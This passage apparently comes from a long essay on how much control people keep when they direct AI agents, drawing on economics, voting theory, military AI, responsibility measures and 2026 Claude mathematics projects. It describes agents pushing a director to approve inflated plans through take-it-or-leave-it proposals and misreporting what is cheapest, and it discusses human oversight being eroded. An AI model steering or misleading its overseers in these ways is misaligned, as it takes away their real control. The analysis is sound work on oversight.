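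In firms, this ignorance has a benefit, because a subordinate works harder to find good projects when the boss is unlikely to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisations always keep their managers somewhat overloaded. Language models probably don't offer this benefit, since there is no obvious reason a model would search less thoroughly because someone might reject its proposal. A director of AI agents therefore has one less reason than a manager of people to avoid intervening.

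The best reply to the argument is in one of Aghion and Tirole's footnotes. An uninformed principal approves everything in their model only because they assume that no project the subordinate would seriously propose can lose her money. If one of the plausible projects would lose her money, and the subordinate can show her evidence she is able to verify, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that project out. Her right to refuse gives her some power even when she knows nothing about the projects. A director who can't read code could likewise refuse any program that has not passed a set of tests she trusts. This works only for faults that someone can test for, and finding out whether people actually use their power to refuse takes experiments.

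Outsiders also can't easily tell how much power a director has. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but subordinates may never make proposals they know will be rejected. A director who rejects 2% of the proposals she sees could have a large influence on the rest, or almost none.

### Take it or leave it

A director who understands a proposal perfectly can still do badly if she can only accept or refuse it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies this problem in local referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and the voters approve or reject it. If they reject it, the budget reverts to a level set in advance by law. The official wants the largest budget that will pass.

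Suppose the director of a small charity would ideally spend £4,000 on a website. The agent that plans the project tends towards £10,000, perhaps because its training rewarded thoroughness. If she refuses the plan, she gets no website and spends nothing. Suppose also that she minds overspending and underspending equally, so £8,000 is as bad for her as £0. An agent that has this information can propose £8,000, and she will accept if, as Romer and Rosenthal assume, people vote yes when they are indifferent. Without that assumption, a proposal of £7,900 would be enough. She has used her formal authority freely and with full information, but she is barely better off, if at all, than with no website.

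The proposer's power depends on what happens after a refusal. If the charity already has a modest website that she values as much as a new £2,000 one, the most she will accept is £6,000. If she values the existing site as much as a new £3,000 one, the limit falls to £5,000. In Romer and Rosenthal's theory of referendums, a worse fallback likewise makes voters accept a larger budget. They predicted that Oregon school districts with a small tax base in 1916 would, other things being equal, spend more in the 1970s, because state law still calculated the fallback budget from the 1916 figure. They also warned that making government agencies justify their budgets from zero could raise spending on programmes that nobody wanted to lose.

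When a director refuses an agent's proposal, the fallback often gets worse as the work goes on. If she refuses a plan on the first morning, she loses a few minutes. Refusing a finished website the night before a charity's appeal opens may leave the appeal without one. She has the same right to refuse both times, but the agent can get her to accept a much worse proposal the night before the appeal.

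In Romer and Rosenthal's account, only one official can make proposals, and the vote happens once. Most directors don't face those limits. The charity's director can reply that she wants a website for £4,000, and if the agent can build one, she gets her ideal. She can also ask a second model for a plan. If it offers one at £5,000, she takes that, and the first model has to come within £1,000 of her ideal to compete. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition would remove all of the proposers' power or only some of it.

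Competition is unlikely to help much if the second model is a copy of the first. Both may favour £10,000, so neither has a reason to undercut the other unless the system rewards the model whose plan the director picks. A real alternative has to come from a model with different leanings, or from a person. To amend the plan, the director has to know that a £4,000 website is possible. If the agent reports that £8,000 is the cheapest workable option and she can't check, her right to amend gives her little control.

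The theory also assumes that the official knows exactly what the voters will accept. An agent that has read the director's correspondence may have a good idea of her limits, but one that knows only the brief has to guess, and might lose her approval by asking for £9,000. A steady tendency to propose larger plans, combined with a single yes-or-no approval at the end, is enough to produce much of the effect, even if the agent isn't scheming.

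### Interpreting the order

The principal and the charity's director at least know what they want before anyone makes a proposal. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that agents based on language models change what human intentions amount to, well before a human approves anything. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic focuses mainly on data fusion, the step that combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture of the battlefield.

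Earlier systems needed their goals programmed in advance, such as sending an alert whenever something crosses a perimeter. A commander could instead tell a language-model agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage, and ask it to find out which. The agent would break the task into smaller goals and choose which sensors to use. It might find a little blue matching the hostage's clothes in images from three cameras. It would also decide when it was confident enough to report and when to ask a human.

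The agent's memory can change these decisions from one occasion to the next. If the agent remembers that the shade of trees once altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, it may accept a weaker match when it sees a similar vehicle in similar surroundings. A programmer could write a fixed rule for when to consult a human, but if a language model has to interpret that rule, the model still determines which cases the rule covers.

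Davidovic concludes that initiative and interpretation have then moved from people to machines, along with the power to make morally and legally important choices and the task of forming the beliefs on which those choices rest. The paper's minimum standard is that human judgment should be a key part of the answer when someone asks why a strike hit one truck and not another. But the answer usually lies in the data that identified the truck, and here agents have selected and interpreted that data. Davidovic therefore thinks such agents are incompatible with the "context-appropriate human judgment and control" called for in the current draft text of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

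The claim covers only some agents, in lethal settings, and it partly concerns systems that may not exist yet. The paper's main example is Lattice, a battle-management platform from the defence company Anduril, and Davidovic notes that there is no public evidence that a language model runs it. But the problem is not remote, because the US defence department plans, in its AI strategy of January 2026, for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

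A defender of these systems could say that people exercised their judgment earlier, when they designed and tested the agents. Davidovic accepts that a human need not decide at every step. But an agent that sets its own intermediate goals, and revises them based on what it remembers, adds many steps between the human intention and the result. At some point, neither the developer's intention nor the commander's explains why the agent chose a particular truck. Davidovic does not say exactly where that point is, but calls this one of the most important questions in the debate.

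Here Davidovic wants an explanation of a single outcome, whereas the tracking condition concerns a pattern across many cases. An agent could respond well to a commander's reasons over a hundred searches without those reasons explaining why it chose a particular truck in the last one. The pattern is probably what matters for most office work, but when the outcome is somebody's death, it is reasonable to ask for an explanation of that outcome as well.

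Davidovic argues that live supervision does not solve the problem either, because no person could follow the volume of data and decisions. Another AI system would have to monitor the agents, and it would also be interpreting the data. The humans supervising that system would be judging whether the agents were performing as expected, not whether the truck is a lawful target.

Davidovic argues that a commander who reasons well about whatever the agents have selected is not exercising judgment in any substantial sense. The most natural objection is that a human still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic answers by comparing the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor makes the decision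 to charge an innocent man, but the main explanation for her mistake is what the officer chose to leave out.

The example is convincing about this prosecutor, but only because the missing evidence was decisive. If the file were complete and had evidence on both sides, two good prosecutors might reach different decisions, and their judgment would then explain much of the outcome. Davidovic also alternates between requiring that human judgment be part of the explanation and requiring that it be one of the main determinants of the outcome. The prosecutor meets the first standard, since she could have asked about an alibi. The person at the end of the chain fails only the second, stricter standard, so the argument depends on it.

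A commander with human analysts also sees only what they pass on. Humans exercise judgment at every stage, but much of it is the analysts' rather than the commander's. Replacing the analysts with agents removes human judgment from the process, as Davidovic says, yet the commander may decide just as much as before. The argument therefore makes a stronger case that humans no longer decide than that the person in charge has lost control. A professor who replaces twenty researchers with agents loses the researchers' judgment but may have the same say over the results as last year.

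Outside war, a director can often recover some of the interpretation by asking the agents to state how they understand the task before they start and to list the evidence they set aside. The Virtual Lab's researchers could also read transcripts and fall back on laboratory tests. But an agent writes the list of omitted evidence too, so this remedy is partial. Davidovic recommends firmer remedies, including parts of the controlling software that no language model interprets, and thinks it would be justified to consider banning these agents but unrealistic to expect a ban.

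### When majorities contradict each other

All three arguments treat the models as a single party with one view. But in some systems several models vote, and the group's view can depend on how someone counts the votes. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) show that a problem legal scholars noticed in courts with more than one judge can affect any group that has to answer connected questions.

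Suppose three models advise on whether to install a software update. The rule is to install it only if it is safe (P) and fixes the fault (Q).

| | P: the update is safe | Q: it fixes the fault | P and Q: install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not. Most of the models answer that the update is safe, most that it fixes the fault, and most that it should not be installed. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Given these same answers, the software installs the update if it counts the votes on P and on Q and draws the conclusion from those, but does not install it if it counts the votes on the conclusion.

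The result can be stranger with more questions. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so each condition passes by two votes to one. If the group decides by voting on each condition separately, it gives up the pay rise, although all three employees are against doing so.

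No better voting rule can remove the problem altogether. List and Pettit prove that when two or more voters judge P, Q, "P and Q" and its negation, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept every combination of individually rational views
- give every voter the same weight
- treat every proposition alike, so that two propositions with the same support get the same answer
- always produce a collective view that answers every question, contains no contradiction and includes whatever follows from it

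Every working system therefore gives up at least one of these. Counting the votes on safety and effectiveness first treats those propositions differently from the conclusion. Letting a lead model's view prevail gives the voters unequal weight. A third option is to require a very large majority. With *k* questions, requiring support from more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the voters never produces contradictory answers, but it may leave questions open. Here *k* is 3, so a proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes. With three models that means all of them, and nothing in the table would pass.

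Whenever most of the models accept "P and Q", most must also accept P and most must accept Q. So for questions of this form, counting votes on each premise installs every update that counting votes on the conclusion would install, and some others as well. Whoever chooses to count by premise therefore makes the system less cautious, whether or not they thought of the choice that way.

Even the order of votes can settle the outcome. Suppose three models rank plans A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If A faces C first, C wins and then loses to B. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes theory in which the person who sets the order has almost dictatorial influence when everyone votes sincerely, but much less when they vote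 strategically. It argues that this influence grows again, even with strategic voters, once the theory allows for the kinds of agenda real legislatures use.

The director may have chosen none of this, since the software's developer can set the counting rule and the order of votes. But List and Pettit also mention an arrangement that would suit a low-volume director well. A group can give one person the power to decide only when the majorities conflict. She would see that most of the models consider the update safe and most expect it to work, but most are against installing it, and she would say what to do. Her one-word answer would be a real decision. The system would have to show her the separate votes, because if she sees only a recommendation to install, she can't know that the majorities conflicted.

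### The group, the developer or no one

Suppose the update is installed because the models' votes on each premise favored it, although two of the three models opposed the update itself, and it brings down a hospital's booking system. It is not obvious who decided to install it.

The decision could be the group's. List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that companies, courts and states can be agents in their own right, and compares them with AI systems. An agent in this sense represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. List thinks we have good reason to believe in group agents because social science can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. People who happen to be walking down the same street are not a group agent, because treating them as one explains nothing.

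By this test, a team of models that keeps a shared record, pursues a goal over several days and acts on what it finds can reasonably be called a group agent. Three models that vote once and keep no record are more like the people in the street. A group agent's view can differ from its members' views. In extreme cases, as List observes, no member holds the view the group acts on, which is what happened with the pay rise.

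According to List, an agent that makes a decision is responsible for it only if it can make moral judgments and respond to them, has access to the relevant information, and has control over the choice. Many companies qualify on this account because they have procedures for judging what is permissible and acting on the answer. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not qualify too. But unlike a company, a team of models has no money for a court to take unless somebody sets some aside.

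If the team does not qualify, perhaps nobody is responsible, leaving the kind of responsibility gap that Nyholm disputes. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, traced such gaps to machines that learn, and argued that society must either stop using these machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. List disagrees that unpredictability alone is an excuse, but accepts that gaps are possible. List adopts a definition from Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap exists when something that is only minimally an agent does harm, no one else is fully responsible, and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible.

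Such gaps existed before AI. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no individual bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the disaster. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) supports civil and even criminal liability for organisations themselves, partly because it might close such gaps.

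List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or human or corporate representatives take full responsibility for them. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that the first condition is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking an AI system's quality. Da Silva argues that the second can work only by applying rules of group responsibility that already have their own justification, so AI does not require new ones. This seems right about liability, but a contract that makes the director's employer compensate the hospital does not establish who decided to install the update.

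That leaves whoever chose the counting rule. List holds that people can be responsible for what a system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised it or designed it. The developer who chose to count premises designed the system, and the director authorised it. Neither chose this particular installation, but the rule foreseeably leads to more installations, and anyone who chose it for that reason made a decision that covers this case. If the director chose it for that reason, the installation carries out her policy, even if she never heard of the update. If the rule was a default she didn't know about, the policy was the developer's, and her final approval makes the decision hers only if she could see the votes.

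## How much difference the director's input makes

If the director of the hospital's system had refused the update, the booking system would have kept running. Her approval made that difference even if she gave it without looking at the update. Philosophers call this comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise a counterfactual test.

Removing a director's input and changing it are two ways to test how much difference it makes, and they may give different answers. Suppose a director asks a group of agents for a report on school meals, and writes "please continue" when they stop halfway. Without her request there would be no report, and if she had asked about school buses, the report would have been about buses instead. Without "please continue", the report might have remained unfinished. But "carry on" or almost any other friendly message would have led to the same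 report, so her encouragement affected, at most, whether the agents finished it.

Removing an input can also make it look less important than it was. If the software would have sent the agents its own reminder a minute later, they would have finished the report with or without her message. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an earlier model for such cases, "counterfactual pivotality". It scores an action 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the action made the difference. In this example, her message scores 1/2 because only one thing would have to change: the reminder would have to be switched off. With no reminder, her message would score 1.

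Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, think this model is of limited use for designing systems, because it works backwards from one known outcome. A designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average over many future cases.

### A measure of the human's share

Their own measure, the Responsibility Quantification model or ResQu, is based on entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a foregone conclusion has none. If the possible values *x* of a quantity *X* have probabilities *p*(*x*), its entropy is

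*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

The human's share of responsibility for an action *Z* is then

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*).

The *Y*s describe the machine. *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the information it collects, *Y*ₐ is its analysis and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given", so the top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the action that remains once all the *Y*s are known. In the model, all of that uncertainty counts as the human's contribution. A score of 0 means that the *Y*s completely determine the action, and a score of 1 means that the action does not depend on them at all.

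Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a simplified weapon that labels each object it detects as a target or not. An operator then decides whether to engage. Her choice determines the action, so the formula reduces to *H*(*X* | *Y*)/*H*(*X*), where *X* is her choice and *Y* is the machine's label.

The same short formula fits a director who rules on refund claims after an AI model has recommended paying or refusing each one. Suppose the model recommends paying half the claims, and she departs from its recommendation 2% of the time, equally often in each direction. She then pays half the claims too, so each ruling is worth one bit. The uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the recommendation is

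0.02 × log₂(1/0.02) + 0.98 × log₂(1/0.98) ≈ 0.113 + 0.029 ≈ 0.14 bits.

Her score is therefore 0.14. She signs every ruling, but anyone who saw the recommendations could predict 98 out of 100 of her rulings. The score is well above 0.02, the share they would get wrong, because an unexpected ruling carries much more information than an expected one.

| How often she departs from the recommendation | Her score |
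|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 2% of the time | 0.14 |
| 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| Half the time | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's share is often low even when the design gives them major functions, and that policies of keeping humans in the loop are therefore misleading. Their operator, if rational, will rely more on a machine she knows to be reliable, so her share will tend to shrink as the machine improves, even though she can still overrule it every time.

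However, a director who always did the opposite of what the model recommended would score zero, as the last row of the table shows, because the recommendation would still predict every ruling. A director who tossed a coin over each claim would score 1, the maximum. Overturning 2% of the recommendations at random gives the same score, 0.14, as overturning 2% because the receipts were forged. Douer and Meyer rule out such behavior in the weapon example by assuming that the operator is rational and wants the best outcome, but someone who calculates the score from a log of rulings can't assume that.

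The score can also be too low. A director might study every claim, form her own view, and agree with the model each time because the model was right. She would score zero, even though she would have stopped a bad recommendation.

The score also depends on what counts as the action. Suppose the agents submit finished plans and always recommend approval, and the director refuses 2% of them. Because the recommendation never varies, it explains none of the variation in her answers, and she scores 1. That score is correct for the approvals, but it leaves out everything the agents decided within the plans.

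For a low-volume director, the formula's most serious gap concerns choices made at the design stage. Suppose she wrote the refund policy that the model applies. Changing one line might reverse thousands of rulings, but the formula counts all of the policy's effects as the machine's because they work through its recommendation. The formula would treat a normative agenda the same way, as well as the threshold that some person had to choose for when the machine in the weapon labels something a target.

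ResQu also assumes that the system's probabilities stay the same over time and that someone can observe it for long enough to estimate them. A director who revises her agenda every week breaks the first assumption. Douer and Meyer advise caution where the assumptions fail. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the model, leaves more complex forms of automation to later work. A research project that happens only once doesn't provide enough observations to estimate the probabilities, so the only way to judge the director's contribution is to examine what she did and compare it with similar projects.

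### Encouragement and the zeta zeros

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models took part in four mathematical projects whose human directors contributed very different things. The first began as an attempt to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the points where this function equals zero all lie on a single vertical line, apart from some that don't matter for the primes.

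In late July, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at proving the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. In early August Sumner told Claude to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Anthropic describes Sumner's input during the run as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

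Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs, describes what Sumner did in more detail. At the start of the August session, the coordinating model wrote to him that the earlier work had left no partial proof, and that it could not fix this "by believing harder". Sumner pressed it to work on the problem anyway, and within half an hour it had started thirteen lines of research. Three of them came from mathematical ideas that Sumner offered, but none of the thirteen produced the result.

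About 21 hours into the session, with almost every report negative, Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions". The coordinator proposed seven, one of which used an obstacle that a subagent had run into earlier and that the coordinator had left unused for twelve hours. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces the exchange and the work that followed. The coordinator asked a new subagent to limit the number of zeros off the line by counting the negative eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the primes. The subagent found that this could not work, so it counted the positive eigenvalues instead and argued that at least half the zeros are on the line.

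Sumner later wrote "Push it to 2/3". Another subagent found the inequality that made this possible, although its brief had recommended a different approach.

Removing the request for more ideas would probably have changed the result. The coordinator was sceptical from the beginning and had not worked on the useful obstacle for half a day. But nobody repeated the session without the request, so this is a judgement about a single case. The effect of changing the request is clearer. It contained no mathematics, and any other call for fresh ideas would very likely have worked as well. Encouragement can therefore be necessary to a result without determining any of its content. The mathematical ideas that Sumner contributed had no visible effect on the proof.

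"Push it to 2/3" had more content, because it set a target, but the coordinator had guessed three minutes earlier that the director would ask for this next. Claude's account describes his part as "thin in content and decisive in direction". The logs support "thin in content". "Decisive in direction" is harder to assess, because the coordinator might have stopped at 1/2 if he hadn't asked for more, even though it had guessed the request.

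### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers if *n* is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. To formalise it, someone has to write out every step, however obvious, in a language such as Lean that lets a computer check the reasoning. Mathematicians expected this to take years.

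Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalisation tools, directed dozens of Claude agents that formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days in August. Anthropic published the result in September. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Peng's mathematical input consisted of occasional instructions about priorities, such as telling the agents to "push" to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the humans wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal.

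That line had a large effect because it specified exactly what the agents had to prove. They could choose how to prove it, but the computer would not accept a neighbouring result, whereas the agents in Sumner's project could satisfy him with one. Peng's later instructions mainly affected the order of the work. The proof needed Mazur's theorem in the case relevant to Fermat, so the agents would have had to get to it eventually. Doing it earlier may have saved time, and might even have saved the project if the budget had been running out, but it did not change what the finished proof established.

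The team's decision to move to Prove2Me before the successful run appears to have mattered more. Several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators at Columbia had designed, keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which, and agents use it to decide what to prove next. The work succeeded after the move, but this is only a rough comparison because other things may have changed at the same time. ResQu would not count any of this toward Peng's contribution.

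In November, Anthropic repeated the formalisation without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers took 28.7 hours. The team produced a third as many output tokens, the units in which language models write, and its proof was a seventh as long.

The lead set the priorities, which Peng had done before. According to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the lead first divided the statements among groups of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes the team had proved three. The lead then postponed 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and assigned nearly all the helpers to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes.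 The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. Late in the run the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split it into 2,418 subtasks and finished it 18 minutes before the run ended.

The second run differed from the first in more than the absence of a human, so it doesn't show that Peng's instructions had been unnecessary. It used a newer model and many more agents. The first team had started from a one-line goal, while the second received 60 statements to prove (59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem), the definitions it needed, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. Much of the work of dividing up the problem was therefore done before the lead began.

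People had also worked on the set-up. More than half of the trial runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, so the researchers gave each agent its own machine and the team a shared database. They also chose the hierarchy of lead and helpers. Measuring what Peng's messages contributed would require running the same model from the same starting materials several times, with and without the messages.

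The second run does show that a model can set priorities well for a project with a precise goal and a good list of milestones. During the run, the software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going. Software can apparently provide the encouragement in Sumner's role, but someone still has to decide whether the project is worth another day.

### The line of attack on the Riemann hypothesis

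On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, so all the zeros are on the line, not just 67.2% of them. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians used several checking programs the next day to confirm that every step was valid.

Alpöge contributed mathematical ideas as well as encouragement. In a letter that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that he had the idea of combining two different techniques from a simplified version of the problem, and that he guided the work to a setting where they might apply to the real one. The proof builds on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*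 explains that Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. From then on Claude contributed more, and Alpöge writes that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

By this account, a different message from Alpöge would have led Claude to attempt a different proof, perhaps one that does not exist. His input shaped the content of the result in a way that Sumner's did not. Sumner's project provides a crude comparison, because Claude worked on the same hypothesis there and failed, under a director who had no approach to suggest. But the models had three months to improve between August and November, and Alpöge's timeline starts with a result related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced on October 6, which nobody working in August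 could have used.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from Alpöge. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a report from the Wall Street Journal, points out that he has not revealed his prompts or his computing budget, so it remains unclear who did what. His letter gives Claude a great deal of credit, so he is less likely to be exaggerating his own part. But after seeing an idea succeed, he can't easily judge whether Claude would have reached it alone.

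Alpöge admits he does not yet understand all the proof. In a footnote he says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge collects comments from several mathematicians who objected to his publishing it in this state. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release the proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal said Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible exposition first. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof does not answer the question "why?", which he considers the object of mathematics.

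Alpöge intends to study the argument and write it up properly. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he told critics of the code that it was full of "garbage" but compiled. The computer check answers the worry that the theorem might be false, but Radziwiłł's complaint would still apply even if nobody doubted any line.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Alpöge seems to have had real authority at the beginning, when he knew which ideas were promising and why, and to have lost much of it as the work moved into mathematics he didn't know. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. The comparison fits the early stage better, since a jockey usually knows where the horse is going. The decision to publish, however, was always a human one. Alpöge held the proof back until the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. His critics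 rightly addressed their complaints to him and not to Claude.

### Whether people still direct better than models

A director's input can make a large difference and still be worse than what a model would have supplied. So it is useful to test what happens when a model replaces the director, as well as when the input is removed or changed.

How often people take part does not show how much difference their input makes. Suppose a software company found that people still steered or contributed to nine in ten of its code changes. Like the 1% of words in the Virtual Lab, that figure would measure only participation. It would count an engineer who redesigned a change the same as one who prompted an agent to resume work, and it would not show whether another model could have done the steering.

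In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) came much closer to testing what happens when the director is replaced. They gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to a "Researcher", sometimes a person and sometimes an AI model, who chose the experiments and drew conclusions from the results but never wrote or saw the code. A separate agent, the "Coder", carried out each experiment and reported back. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, and it was not told whether the Researcher was a person or a model. Every Researcher was, in effect, directing an AI agent.

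Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, with at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They compared how much computing each Researcher needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, at roughly a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt.

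This comparison isolates the director's effect better than any of the mathematical projects do, because the director changed while the Coder, the tasks and the computing limits stayed the same. It partly supports the case for low-volume directors, since a person or model who only describes experiments can more than halve the computing that a project needs. Choosing experiments is therefore a real contribution, even when somebody else does all the work. But the comparison also shows that people no longer have a secure advantage in deciding what to do next.

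The size of the models' lead is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its true advantage over the best expert could be slight. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, which would mean no advantage. Both models refused one of the eight tasks. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the comparison doesn't cover a person and a model choosing experiments together, as many researchers now do. The tasks also had quick feedback and clear scores, which favour anyone who learns fast from a series of trials.

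The leading models' efficiency multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has risen more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months. A director who adds value today by choosing good experiments may therefore not add much that way next year.

She may still add something by deciding what the experiments are for. In TasteVal, the aim is a score that Jaffe and Sherburn set in advance, and a Researcher is better if it scores higher or gets there sooner. The transport planner choosing among bus networks has no such score until she decides how much a night bus is worth compared with a faster journey to work. A model might predict her answer, as Claude's coordinator predicted Sumner's next request. But if the prediction is wrong, her answer should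 override it, because the aim was to give her city the network it wanted.

Choosing a worthwhile research problem lies somewhere between these two kinds of decision, since it takes both expertise and a view of what matters. Jaffe and Sherburn include it in their definition of research taste, but TasteVal does not test it, because every task comes with its problem already fixed. The mathematical projects also offer little evidence, because their directors chose among problems that other people had posed long before. Fermat wrote down his theorem around 1637, and Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859. Only Sumner's project ended with a different problem from the one its director had set, and the agents made that change.

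## Whether the director can judge the work

The hospital director's right to refuse updates was useful only if she could tell the harmful update from a safe one. Otherwise, she had no reason to refuse the harmful one. Refusing every update would leave the system without repairs it needed, and refusing one in ten at random would mostly stop good ones.

### Following wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Researchers documented it long before language models existed. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their satellite navigation into rivers, and an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road. A director reading an agent's report usually has less evidence to judge by than a driver looking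 through a windscreen.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people treat a chatbot's answers. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from handing over a limited task while still thinking about the problem, as someone does with a calculator.

Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in all, used seven short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

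In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant, which they consulted on slightly more than half the puzzles. Those who consulted it followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with the assistant solved 71.0% of those for which it had the right answer and 31.5% of the others. People with the assistant were also more confident (77% against 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

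The 79.8% overstates the harm the assistant did, because many of these people would have reached the same wrong answer on their own. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of that harm. But a director's job is to catch errors, and the 79.8% is the relevant figure for that because it measures how often the human check failed.

Money and feedback helped people reject wrong answers. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed the right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious of the assistant. Shaw and Nave introduced the payments and the feedback together, so we can't tell which of them caused the improvement. Across all the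 experiments, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong still reached the right answer 19.7% of the time. This rose to 37.1% with money and feedback, and fell to 6.2% with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle.

Directors of AI agents often work under conditions closer to the 30-second limit. They may be in a hurry, and if a research plan is bad, they may find out months later or never.

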